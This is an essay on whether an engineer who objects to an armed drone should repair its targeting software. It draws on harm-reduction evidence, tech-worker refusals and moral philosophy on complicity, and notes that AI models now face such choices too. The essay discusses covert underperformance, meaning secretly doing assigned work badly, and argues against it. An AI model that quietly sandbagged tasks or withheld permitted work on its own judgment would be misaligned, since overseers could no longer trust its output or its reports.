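# When refusing to help makes a dangerous system less safe

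## How a refusal can change a system

An engineer works for a company that makes an armed drone, and thinks the drone should not exist. A manager asks the engineer to fix a fault in the drone's targeting software. When a truck passes behind a building, the software sometimes starts tracking a bus on the far side instead. Fixing the fault would probably save people on buses. It would also give the air force a drone it can trust, which it may then fly more often, on strikes the engineer considers wrong.

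Engineers, doctors, companies and, more recently, AI models have had to choose whether to help with a dangerous system. The choice has come up over weapons code, missile defence, the locks on nuclear weapons, wiretaps, facial recognition, executions, interrogation, and the Pentagon's use of commercial AI. People who refuse usually hope to stop the system, or at least to have no part in it. But the system may go ahead anyway, with more bugs, weaker security or looser control than it would have had with their help.

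### Two kinds of harm

If the drone hits the bus, that is malfunction harm, which a system does when it fails, someone hacks it, or it escapes its operators' control. If the drone hits the truck and the strike was wrong, that is intended-use harm, because the system did what its operators wanted.

Others have drawn nearly the same distinction. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a handbook chapter on why employees protest against AI products, concerns harms that arise even when the technology is reliable. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists malfunctions (including loss of control) separately from malicious use. "Malicious use" is narrower than intended-use harm, though, because it suggests criminals, while the engineer objects to what a lawful air force does on purpose.

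The repair is part of software assurance, the work of establishing justified confidence that software does what it should and resists attack. People write down what the program must do, review and test the code, sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification, and repair what they find. SEBoK's *Software Assurance* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, defines the term as a level of confidence that software functions as intended and has no vulnerabilities, planted or accidental. The confidence is never total. *Software Assurance Measurement* (Woody and Ellison, 2017) cites an American average of about 6,000 defects per million lines of code.

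A system that works "as intended" does what its owner intends, so a repair can reduce one of the two harms while increasing the other. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs weapons able to select targets, requires rigorous testing so that a weapon completes its engagements "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and breaks off or requests more operator input if it cannot. It also requires protection against tampering and hacking. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed human error, coding errors and enemy cyber attack among the causes of failure. An engineer who removes any of these causes makes the weapon less likely to hit the wrong thing, but also more likely to hit whatever the commander picked.

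The directive also addresses the commander's choices. It tells the people who use these weapons to obey the law of war, and it asks for technology that the relevant personnel can audit. An audit log can expose an unlawful order as well as a software bug, so some assurance work restrains the operators too. The line between the two harms also depends on the definition of "unintended engagement", which determines which deaths count as failures. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 revision had changed that definition in a potentially troublesome way.

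### How refusing can make a system worse

If the engineer refuses and the drone programme carries on, the most direct loss is skill. The engineer may be the only person who knows why the tracker confuses a truck with a bus, and a newcomer may take months to find the cause or may patch only the symptom. If the fault keeps triggering a safety check that grounds the drone, and nobody will repair the fault, a squadron under pressure also has a reason to switch off the check.

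When objectors leave, people with fewer objections take their places, and those people may also care less about making the system safe. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested something close to this in a Zurich laboratory. They first used a game that rewarded lying to separate participants with low moral concern from those with high moral concern. Groups of six then competed for four jobs. In the harmful version of the job, a worker chose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans and moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Computer-simulated workers would take any job the humans priced too high, so all four jobs got done whatever anyone decided. A hired worker could give up 0.20 Swiss francs of pay to move 0.40 francs instead of 0.60.

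Someone who cared only about results should have wanted the harmful job, because only the person holding it could reduce the harm. People with high moral concern mostly did not reason this way. Those with low moral concern were 21.5 percentage points more likely to end up in the harmful jobs. They were also less willing to pay for a better outcome, choosing the costly option 16% of the time across harmful and beneficial jobs combined, compared with 40% for people with high concern.

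That supports the worry, but another result from the same experiment counts against it. Workers as a whole paid for the better outcome about 34% of the time in the harmful jobs and about 17% in the beneficial ones, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Harmful work paid more, and Schneider and colleagues cautiously suggest that better-paid workers could more easily afford to act on their moral concerns. In any case, the experiment measured only willingness to give up small sums of money, so it doesn't show whether anyone writes careful code.

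AI may also do some of the work of an engineer who refuses. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported on guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. As AI takes over more programming, one engineer's absence should have less effect on whether the work gets done, but it could still affect how well anyone checks it.

A refusal can also end a person's influence inside an organization. Nine outside experts on the ethics board of Axon, the company that makes the Taser, resigned together in June 2022. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists what they believed they had achieved by staying until then: Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products and had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media. The board had just voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of Taser-armed drones,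 and had set out the controls it would want if Axon ran the trial anyway. Axon then announced, without consulting the board, a plan to station such drones in schools and other public places. By resigning, the nine gave up their chance to press for those controls.

### How refusing can make things better

On the day of the resignations, Axon said it was halting its Taser drone project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Those who resigned had seen the plans up close, and they used their statement to tell the public what the company had been planning. Fifteen months later, The Markup (2023) reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The resignations were effective against one product, at least for a time, but did not take the company out of the drone business.

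Refusals that stop a project outright are harder to document, because the evidence is that something didn't happen. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) counts the proposed registry of Muslims in the United States as a project stopped this way. After the 2016 election, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to build databases that target people by religion or national origin, and several large firms made similar commitments. The Trump administration did not pursue the registry, though it may have had other reasons.

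More often, a refusal slows a project or shrinks it. In 2018, nine Google engineers declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), one insider said Google postponed the feature and another said the group got it cut back. The engineers were withholding a safeguard, but it mattered mainly because Google might struggle to win sensitive government contracts without it. Amazon and Microsoft already held the certificates such work often requires, so the likely result was that Google lost a sale and the government's data went to a rival that had the protection. Bloomberg reported no case of an agency ending up with a less secure system.

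The refusal also did not last. The feature was not hard to build, and Google could easily have found other engineers for it. Fortune (2021) reported that by November 2021 Google wanted part of a similar Pentagon cloud contract. A three-year delay does very little good unless people use the time to write rules.

People who refuse to help can also ask for a redesign. In April 2018, more than 50 AI and robotics researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a weapons laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They refused to work with anyone there until its president assured them that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They called off the boycott within days (Conn, 2018). It is doubtful that the boycott changed KAIST's plans, because *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*,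 in Times Higher Education, reports that the president denied the university had ever intended to build such weapons.

Success may also be getting rarer. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, argues that employers have adapted by retaliating more against activists and signing contracts that rule out cancellation under staff pressure.

### Forms of refusal

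An engineer can do more than accept or refuse. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis (2026)*, a study of computer science students looking for jobs in Canada and the United States, offered several levels of objection to military work. A student could avoid only the teams that supply the military directly, avoid teams that might supply it indirectly, or avoid the whole company. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a survey of machine learning researchers, asked those who opposed such work what they would do if their own organisation took up lethal autonomous weapons. The choices ranged from doing nothing, to avoiding the project or complaining to a superior, to protesting publicly or resigning.

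Someone who refuses only one use of a system can keep making the repairs that a total refusal would withhold. The drone engineer, for example, might fix the tracker but decline to add software that recognises faces. This only works if the engineer can find out what the work is for, which is often impossible on secret projects. In a 2026 report on Google employees who opposed classified military work, The Next Web described the Pentagon's assurances as the only guarantee of any limits the company might negotiate.

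How a person refuses matters as much as how much they refuse. An open refusal means declining a task, or part of it, and saying so. The manager then knows that the fault is still there and can look for someone else, ground the drone or accept the risk. Covert underperformance means appearing to do the task while doing it badly, whether on purpose or not. Abdalla's list of worker tactics includes some that managers could easily miss, such as minimal productivity, collective delays and sabotage of products. Whatever the engineer's motives, covert underperformance is the worst outcome for the people on the bus, because the tracker still fails and the air force believes that someone has fixed it.

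### Comparing the expected harm

A little algebra shows how these effects trade off. It needs five quantities:

- H is the harm the system does if the engineer refuses, the system goes ahead, and a substitute does the work.
- m is the share of H that comes from malfunctions.
- r is the fraction of malfunction harm that the engineer's help removes, beyond what the substitute would manage.
- g is the growth in use that the engineer's help causes.
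- q is the chance that refusing stops the system.

If the engineer refuses, the system survives with probability 1 − q, so the expected harm is (1 − q)H. If the engineer helps, malfunction harm falls from mH to m(1 − r)H while intended-use harm stays at (1 − m)H. The two add up to (1 − mr)H. Extra use then multiplies the total by 1 + g. Refusing does less expected harm when

(1 − q) < (1 + g)(1 − mr).

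Suppose H is 100 deaths, a fifth of them come from malfunctions (m = 0.2), and the engineer would halve those (r = 0.5) without affecting how often the drone flies (g = 0). Helping would reduce deaths from 100 to 90. Refusing would reduce expected deaths to 90 if it had a 10% chance of stopping the drone, and to fewer if the chance were higher. The table shows results for other inputs.

| m | r | g | Deaths if the engineer helps | Refusing does less harm if q exceeds |
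|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 94.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 57.75 | 42.25% |

Whether refusing is justified depends mostly on m, which reflects how much of the harm is deliberate rather than accidental. When nearly all the harm comes from accidents, a good engineer prevents so much of it that refusing is justified only if it has a strong chance of stopping the system. Even a perfect repair leaves most of the harm in place when most of it is deliberate.

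Even a small increase in use can cancel the benefit of helping. In the second row, 5% more flying wipes out almost half the benefit of the repair. Beyond about 11%, helping does more harm than leaving the job to the substitute, even if refusing has no chance of stopping anything. People do use things more, or less carefully, once those things are safer, which is known as risk compensation. This has long been a concern in harm reduction, the practice of making an activity less damaging without requiring that it stop. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction* uses a formula from the researchers MacCoun and Reuter, in which total harm is the harm per use, times the intensity of each person's use, times the number of users. The chapter warns that these factors are not independent, since a drug that seems less dangerous may tempt more people to start. An engineer's help could also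 raise g if a respected name makes the weapon easier to defend in public.

Covert underperformance fits the same formula with a negative r. If bad work makes malfunctions 50% more common, deaths rise from 100 to 110. If the air force also flies 5% more because it thinks the tracker is fixed, they rise to 115.5.

Nobody knows these numbers, so the engineer has to guess how good the substitute will be, how commanders will behave, and whether managers will give way. Some of these guesses are related. An engineer who is hard to replace has a large r, which argues for helping, but losing that engineer would also hurt the company most, which raises q. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) provides some indirect evidence for the effect on q. It examined 71 incidents in which AI harmed workers and found that employers were more likely to fix the problem when the workers had expertise or bargaining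 power. However, those workers were complaining about harm to themselves, and employers may listen less when the victims are strangers abroad.

Even m is partly a moral judgement. An officer who thinks almost every intended strike is justified will count only the mistakes as harm and put m near 1, while the engineer who thinks most of the strikes are wrong will put it far lower. They could agree on every fact about the drone and still get opposite answers from the formula.

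It also counts a stopped system as harmless, although the air force might go back to an older bomb that kills more bystanders. It adds up all deaths regardless of who dies, but a repair that spares bus passengers in one town and brings more strikes on another moves some of the harm to other people even as it reduces the total. And it covers only one decision, although one engineer's refusal may make it easier for the next person to refuse, or lead the company to hire people who never object.

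Finally, the formula does not account for duties. Many people think they should not take part in a wrong even when someone else will do it anyway. One participant in the Zurich experiment walked out of a session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing this would not change the final donations.

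## The moral arguments for helping and for refusing

Harm reduction got its name in drug policy, where doctors and outreach workers had to decide whether to help people inject heroin more safely. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management* traces the practice to clinics that supplied narcotics to addicts in the early 1900s, but it became prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, as hepatitis B and then HIV spread.

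### Needle exchange

Blood left in a used syringe can carry HIV. A needle exchange takes in used syringes and gives out sterile ones, usually along with condoms, HIV tests and referrals to drug treatment, and nobody has to promise to stop injecting. The staff may think heroin is a disaster for the person using it, but they still provide a sterile syringe because that person will probably inject with or without one.

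Most of the evidence on needle exchanges comes from comparing people who use them with people who don't, so some of the difference may reflect who chooses to go. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission* (Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos, 2024) gathered 33 systematic reviews of measures for people who inject drugs. One pooled 12 observational studies and found a 34% lower risk of HIV transmission with needle exchange, though the margin of error ran from 57% lower to 1% higher. In the better studies the risk was 58% lower, and the margin of error excluded no effect. Most of the 33 reviews were of low or critically low quality, and the results for hepatitis C were mixed. Needle exchanges very likely prevent HIV transmission, but the size of the effect isn't known precisely.

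The US Congress banned federal funding for needle exchanges in the late 1980s, lifted the ban in 2009, and later revived it through an amendment to a spending bill (Human Rights Watch, 2012). Lurie and Drucker (1997), in *An Opportunity Lost*, estimated that a national programme like Australia's would have prevented between 4,394 and 9,666 HIV infections from 1987 to 1995 among drug users, their sexual partners and their children. The lower figure assumes that exchanges cut new infections by 15% and the higher one assumes 33%, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of those percentages. It also reflects the lack of a national programme, which involves more than the funding ban alone.

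Washington, DC, offers a more direct test. From 1998 to 2007 Congress barred the city from spending even its own revenue on needle exchanges, a restriction that applied to no other American city. One charity kept a small exchange going with private money. When the ban ended, the city began spending $650,000 a year on the work. In *Impact Evaluation of a Policy Intervention for HIV Prevention in Washington, DC*, Ruiz, O’Rourke and Allen (2015) used the earlier trend to project 296 injection-related HIV diagnoses over the next two years. The city recorded 176, and the researchers credited the policy change with preventing the other 120. That probably overstates its effect, because diagnoses were already falling, the city had changed how it counted them, and the drop appeared almost as soon as the new programme started, even though people often learn they have HIV years after catching it.

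Scott County, in rural Indiana, had no syringe exchange when HIV arrived. The county normally saw fewer than five new cases a year. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reports that the state began investigating a cluster of 11 cases in January 2015 and had diagnosed 135 people by 21 April. Most of them had links to others who shared syringes to inject a prescription painkiller. The state responded in March 2015, after the epidemic had peaked. Yale research described in Medical Xpress' *New study finds HIV outbreak in Indiana could have been prevented* (2018) concluded that the response probably came too late to make much difference. According to HCPLive's report on the same research, a strong response at the start of 2013 could have limited the outbreak to 56 infections instead of more than 180, and one in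 April 2011 could have limited it to ten.

The Yale figures cover a whole containment effort, but Goedel, King and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the exchange in *Implementation of Syringe Services Programs to Prevent Rapid Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* by simulating five years in the county after a single infection. With no exchange, an average of 176 people who injected drugs caught HIV. The average fell to 69 when an exchange opened ten months after the first infection, and to 22 when one was already open. Another model, which the R Street Institute's *Why States Should Think Twice Before Banning SSPs* cites, projected that new cases would be 60% higher within five years if the county closed its existing exchange.

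These results all come from models, but in every model, withholding clean needles damaged many people's health. It is harder to tell whether handing them out causes deaths in some other way.

In *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (2022), the economist Analisa Packham compared 79 counties where syringe exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. She estimated that after an opening, HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, or about one case per county per year, while deaths involving opioids rose by 21.6%, or two to three per county per year. Packham ran the analysis in 105 ways. The estimated effect on opioid deaths was an increase in all of them and was statistically significant at the 5% level in 76. The HIV result was less robust. The estimate was a decrease in 95 of the 105 analyses, but it was significant even at the looser 10% level in only 24.

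Risk compensation could explain the deaths, because free supplies make injecting cheaper and less frightening. Packham suggests that exchanges also introduce users to each other and to stronger drugs. Treatment referrals did little to offset this at an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, where only 1% of clients accepted a referral.

Stacey McKenna, reviewing the study for the think tank R Street, suggests that the spread of fentanyl could explain the rise in deaths instead. Fentanyl, an opioid many times stronger than heroin, reached different places at different times, and a county might well have opened an exchange because fentanyl had just arrived. Deaths would then have risen after the opening even if the exchange hadn't caused them. Packham did check that deaths in the two groups of counties had followed similar trends beforehand, but this can't rule out fentanyl arriving at about the same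 time as the exchange. The effect was largest in counties that opened exchanges from 2013 on, when fentanyl was spreading, which fits either explanation. McKenna adds that new exchanges in those years may not have had enough naloxone, the drug that reverses an overdose.

By contrast, Pieters (2026), in *New Study Projects Thousands of Preventable Deaths*, reports on a more recent simulation of cuts to federal funding for exchanges. In the worst case, an 80% cut led to 39,600 extra deaths over five years, 15,600 of them from overdoses. But these results depend on what the simulation's builders assumed about exchanges, so they don't refute Packham. Many studies provide evidence that exchanges prevent HIV, while the evidence that they cause overdoses comes mainly from one study and has a plausible rival explanation. If Packham is right, though, some exchanges caused more deaths than they prevented,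 because the HIV infections they prevented would have been treatable.

Needle exchange is the best model for an argument that the drone engineer has a duty to help. The argument is that the wrong will go ahead anyway, and a fairly cheap repair would spare people needless suffering. The duty lasts only as long as the figures support it, which is why the dispute over overdoses matters so much. The two cases also differ greatly in who asks for the help. The person who takes a clean needle has asked for it and is the main person it protects. The engineer's client is the air force, and the people underneath the drone, whom the repair would protect, haven't asked for it.

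### Low-tar cigarettes

Researchers have looked for risk compensation outside drug policy too. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to seat belts and other compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect that offsets only part of the benefit. A seat belt still restrains a reckless driver, so some of the protection remains.

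Low-tar cigarettes provided little of the protection they seemed to offer. From the 1960s, American laboratories measured a brand's tar with a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Tobacco companies lowered the readings partly by putting tiny ventilation holes in the filter, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke. But people smoke for nicotine, and they got their usual dose by puffing harder, puffing more often, or covering the holes with their lips and fingers.

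The average tar rating of cigarettes sold in the United States fell from nearly 40 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the 1990s. A 2001 review by the National Cancer Institute, *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine*, found no convincing evidence that these changes had brought an important reduction in disease. In a 2004 *BMJ* study of about 940,000 American adults, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues found that smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar brands had about the same risk of dying from lung cancer as smokers of medium-tar filtered brands. The risk for smokers of unfiltered high-tar brands was higher, by about 44% for men and 64% for women. The move to filters may therefore have reduced the risk, but further cuts in the tar rating apparently did not.

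Many worried smokers switched to "light" brands when they might have quit. Federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that tobacco companies had promoted these brands as less harmful while knowing that they weren't, and in 2009 Congress banned the words "light", "low" and "mild" from cigarette packs. The tar ratings had made the problem worse because they came from an official test, and a smoker who distrusted a tobacco company might still trust a number that the government had approved. This resembles legitimation, where a practice gains support because respected people or firms take part in it.

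The engineer's repair could fail in the same way. Suppose the tracker passes every trial on a test range with one truck and one bus. Crews who hear that the fault is gone start using the drone in crowded streets, where the tracker still makes errors. The accident rate stays about the same, and ministers can now cite a successful test. So the duty to help depends on whether the repair works where crews will use the drone. An engineer who can't find out has a much weaker reason to take part, and one who learns that the trials are misleading has a good reason to say so in public.

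### George and the keener chemist

Someone who judges acts only by their results could settle much of this with better figures. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that results alone could not settle a question like the engineer's. His 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness overall, is built around two invented cases.

The first is about a chemist named George. *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, reproduces its opening. George has just finished a doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will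 continue without him, and that the post will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

In the other case, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American village where a soldier, Pedro, is about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one of them, the rest will go free. A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job and that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought this was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but in both cases he objected to how quickly the utilitarian reaches these conclusions.

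Part of the objection concerns what Williams called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people, but Jim's refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot. Describing the deaths as something Jim does through Pedro ignores Pedro's own intentions. Similarly, if an engineer refuses to repair the tracker, an officer still has to decide to send a drone with a known fault over a bus route.

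The rest of the objection is about integrity. People build their lives around commitments, such as a cause, a person or a hatred of cruelty. A utilitarian can count the satisfaction George gets from opposing chemical weapons, but only as one item in a total that includes everybody else's satisfactions. Whenever acting against the commitment would produce a higher total, George has to drop it. His career then depends on how enthusiastic his rival is about nerve gas.

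Williams argued that a utilitarian can't deal with this by adding George's distress to the sum. If taking the job is best before anyone counts the distress, then by utilitarian standards the distress is irrational and shouldn't count. Williams compared it to a society in which most people can't stand the sight of a harmless minority. Few utilitarians would want that disgust to count in favour of removing the minority. If irrational feelings don't count there, George's don't either. Williams wrote that to regard one's own moral feelings in this way is "to lose a sense of one's moral identity".

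Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reply bluntly that people who may die from a new nerve gas have no reason to care about George's integrity. Williams admitted that the captives in Jim's case rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity. Peter Railton gave a subtler reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). A person who constantly recalculated everything would be a bad friend and an unreliable ally, so a good consequentialist may have reason to become someone with firm commitments who doesn't usually calculate. On that view, George may be a better person for being unable to take the job, even if taking it would do more good. This explains why integrity is worth having, but it doesn't help someone who can see that refusing will lead to deaths and asks whether to refuse anyway.

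Williams's argument supports the engineer's permission to refuse, but not a duty to refuse. Williams didn't claim that George must turn the job down whatever the cost, and the verdict on Jim suggests that twenty lives can override a commitment. The engineer is in roughly George's position if the fault in the tracker threatens one bus a decade, and nearer to Jim's if it threatens one a week. The permission also depends on having a commitment, so an engineer who simply dislikes the project or finds it embarrassing can't appeal to integrity.

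George and the engineer also differ in how they would do good. The engineer would make the drone safer by working carefully, while George would make the laboratory less dangerous by working with less zeal than the rival. The laboratory would then be paying for research it wasn't fully getting. If George hid this, he would be covertly underperforming, and the utilitarian case for taking the job might depend on his doing so.

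### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's argument in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". Scientists have used the argument to defend research on chemical weapons, and at the time people were using it to defend British arms sales to South Africa. Glover points out that if the argument works in these cases, it works for almost anything, including working as a hired killer or overseeing a gas chamber, because someone else will always take the job.

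Glover separates the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that its effect is too small to matter, and he answers the second with a story. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so a week later each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a real harm, each act counts as its share of the total. An engineer who writes one of the thousand pieces of code in a drone is therefore responsible for a thousandth of the harm it does.

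This doesn't settle the question of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the refused work and how well. The villagers keep a hundred beans if one bandit stays at home, but if George turns down the job, his rival takes it. Glover doubts that it helps to ask what would happen if every chemist took such a job. David Lyons, another philosopher, had argued that the act needs a full description. The question would then be what happens if every chemist takes such a job when an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing changes.

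Glover thinks side effects give a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something useful to do instead, while the rivals for the job may not care whether their work is useful. Taking the job also helps legitimize it among colleagues who respect the scientist. Refusing on principle can slightly improve the moral climate of science, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Williams expected less from a refusal because he thought someone in George's position isn't public enough to set an example.

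Glover also considers the scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as possible without getting fired. Consequentialists can justify the occasional lie, but Glover thinks it is much harder to justify a working life that requires constant lying, because people are bad at confining deceit to one part of their lives. The scientist may also come to feel a self-disgust that reasoning can't remove, and people who lose respect for themselves tend to behave worse. This is a strong argument against George's slow research and against any engineer's plan to quietly leave the bug in the tracker.

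These arguments may not support refusing, even though most people want that answer. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing. In that case, the side effects could favour taking the job.

One objection to the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway doesn't depend on side effects. If two gunmen shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Hardly anyone would let both gunmen go free. A person can be guilty of an act even if it made no difference to the outcome.

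People who use replaceability as an excuse seldom notice that it also weakens the duty to help. If an equally careful engineer is waiting for the job, the people on the bus are no safer when the first engineer stays. The first engineer has a duty to help only if the likely substitute would do the work less carefully. An engineer can consistently justify staying on the drone programme by saying both that "someone else will do it" and that "nobody else will do it as carefully", provided the first claim is true of the drone and the second is true of the repair.

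A duty to refuse whatever the results needs a principle that doesn't depend on results. Glover took one from the Nobel lecture of the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who urged ordinary people to take no part in lies even if lies came to rule the world. Professional bodies have applied similar rules to particular acts, such as doctors helping at executions and psychologists helping at interrogations. Glover sees value in such independence because it weakens the social pressure on everyone else, but this is again an argument from results. Taken strictly, Solzhenitsyn's principle requires the engineer to refuse even if a bus crashes every day. It also requires a clear idea of what counts as taking part, since even the cook who feeds the pilots on an air base and the company that runs their payroll could be said to take part.

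### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to answer that question in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They treat complicity as something that comes in degrees. A person is complicit when they contribute to a wrong that someone else commits, and how much blame they deserve depends on several factors:

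- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the contributor is, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and whether they knew (or should have known) that they were contributing and that the main act was wrong;
- how much they contributed, which depends on how central the contribution was, how close it came to the wrong itself, and whether anyone could still undo it;
- how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

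Roughly, Lepora and Goodin multiply the first three factors together, so the result is zero if the contributor knew nothing or contributed nothing. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose then adds to the blame. A contribution counts if it would have been essential in some plausible course of events, even if the wrongdoer could have managed without it. Neither the gunmen nor George could use this account to defend themselves.

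Lepora and Goodin think that a person can be complicit and still do the right thing. One of their examples is the camps in Zaire that held Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. Many of the genocide's organisers controlled the camps and took a share of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out that November. Other sections stayed longer because the refugees needed doctors, but by staying they helped to sustain murderers. Whether they should have left depended on how much they contributed to the murderers' plans and how many of their patients would have died without them.

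Scoring the engineer's complicity shows why it makes sense to refuse some tasks and not others. The strikes are equally bad, and the engineer knows as much about them, whatever the task, but the engineer's contribution to them varies. Software that recognises a target's face is central to killing that person, while the tracker repair contributes to some strikes and prevents some accidents. An engineer who repairs the tracker only to protect people on buses doesn't share the air force's purpose. The repair therefore involves moderate complicity, and there is much to weigh against it. An engineer who secretly botches the repair contributes less to the strikes but becomes directly responsible, with others, for the next bus crash, which is worse than being an accomplice.

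The factors have no natural units, and two honest people could score the same engineer quite differently. Even so, this account explains why the programmer bears more responsibility than the cook, which a strict rule against taking part can't explain. It gives the engineer a reason to refuse that grows with each factor but that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

### The gentle murder

The arguments so far have concerned whether to take part. James Forrester's "Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan" (1984) is about what people owe once a wrong is going ahead. Forrester meant it as a puzzle in deontic logic, the formal study of "ought" and "may". It starts with a rule most people would accept: if you murder someone, you ought to murder them gently, because a painless murder is still murder but is better than a slow one. Now suppose Smith is going to murder Jones.

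1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently (from 2 and 3).
5. Smith can't murder Jones gently without murdering Jones.
6. If a person ought to do A, and doing A necessarily involves doing B, then that person ought to do B.
7. So Smith ought to murder Jones (from 4, 5 and 6).

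The last line contradicts the first. Line 6 is a theorem of standard deontic logic and usually looks harmless. For example, if someone ought to post a letter by noon, they ought to post the letter. Forrester concluded that the rule is false. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested instead that the "ought" in line 2 applies only to the gentleness. On his reading, if there is a murder, it ought to be gentle, but nothing follows about whether there ought to be one.

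Many logicians would block the argument earlier, by treating line 2 as a conditional duty. If we rank all the ways things could go, the best ones contain no murder, and line 2 means only that the best of those with a murder are the ones where it is gentle. Smith being about to commit murder doesn't turn this into an unconditional duty to murder gently, because Smith still has the better option of not doing it. Whichever solution is right, the lesson for ethics is much the same: there are real duties about how to carry out a wrong, but they never make the wrong acceptable.

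The air force plainly has a duty of this sort. If it is going to carry out strikes it shouldn't, it should at least use a drone that can distinguish a truck from a bus. It is less clear that the engineer has such a duty. In the gentle murder case, Smith ought to kill gently if he kills at all, but it doesn't follow that a pharmacist ought to sell him a painless poison. Deriving a duty for the engineer from the air force's duty requires a further premise, such as a general duty to rescue people when doing so requires little sacrifice.

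An engineer who has already agreed to do the repair ought to do it well, even if they ought not to have taken it on. But "well" can mean two things. If Smith is going to murder Jones, he ought to do it gently, for Jones's sake, but he has no duty to do it efficiently. A repair that stops the drone's tracker from jumping to a bus is gentle in this sense. A change that lets the drone find its target twice as fast is only efficient, and an engineer who thinks the strikes are wrong has no duty to make it. In real software, the same few lines of code may have both effects.

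### All or nothing

Joe Horton reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). In his example, a building is collapsing on two children. You can save one or both, but either rescue will crush your arms. Saving neither seems permissible, since nobody has to give up their arms for strangers. Saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other without further injury. Together, these judgements seem to imply that someone unwilling to save both children should save neither, which is strange because one more child dies than if they had saved one.

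Horton's solution is that the sacrifice excuses only people who are unwilling to make it. If you would rather keep your arms, you may save neither child. But if you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, losing them is no longer your reason for leaving the other, so it would be wrong to save only one or to save neither.

An engineer who helps gives up a clear conscience, which corresponds to the rescuer's arms in Horton's example. Working on a programme that one thinks is wrong is a serious sacrifice, and by Horton's reasoning the engineer is free to avoid it by staying out. The extent of that freedom depends on how serious the sacrifice is. If it amounts to a few uncomfortable weeks, and the repair would save dozens of people, helping looks like an easy rescue, and most people think easy rescues are compulsory.

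An engineer who joins has accepted the burden of doing so. Suppose the tracker has two faults in the same file, one that grounds the drone and one that makes it follow buses. Repairing only the first would satisfy the manager. But if repairing the second takes no extra effort, leaving it out is wrong, even though the engineer could have refused the whole job.

This shouldn't make anyone suspicious of partial refusals. An engineer who repairs both faults but declines to add face recognition has done as much good as they could, if they are right that face recognition would mostly lead to more wrongful strikes. A manager can't use Horton's problem to insist that an engineer do all of the work or none of it, since the people on the bus are better off if the engineer does part of it than if they do none. An engineer who is permitted to leave the programme altogether must still tell the manager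 about the fault that makes the drone follow buses, because doing so requires almost no sacrifice.

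## Faults in weapons software and what outside experts have fixed

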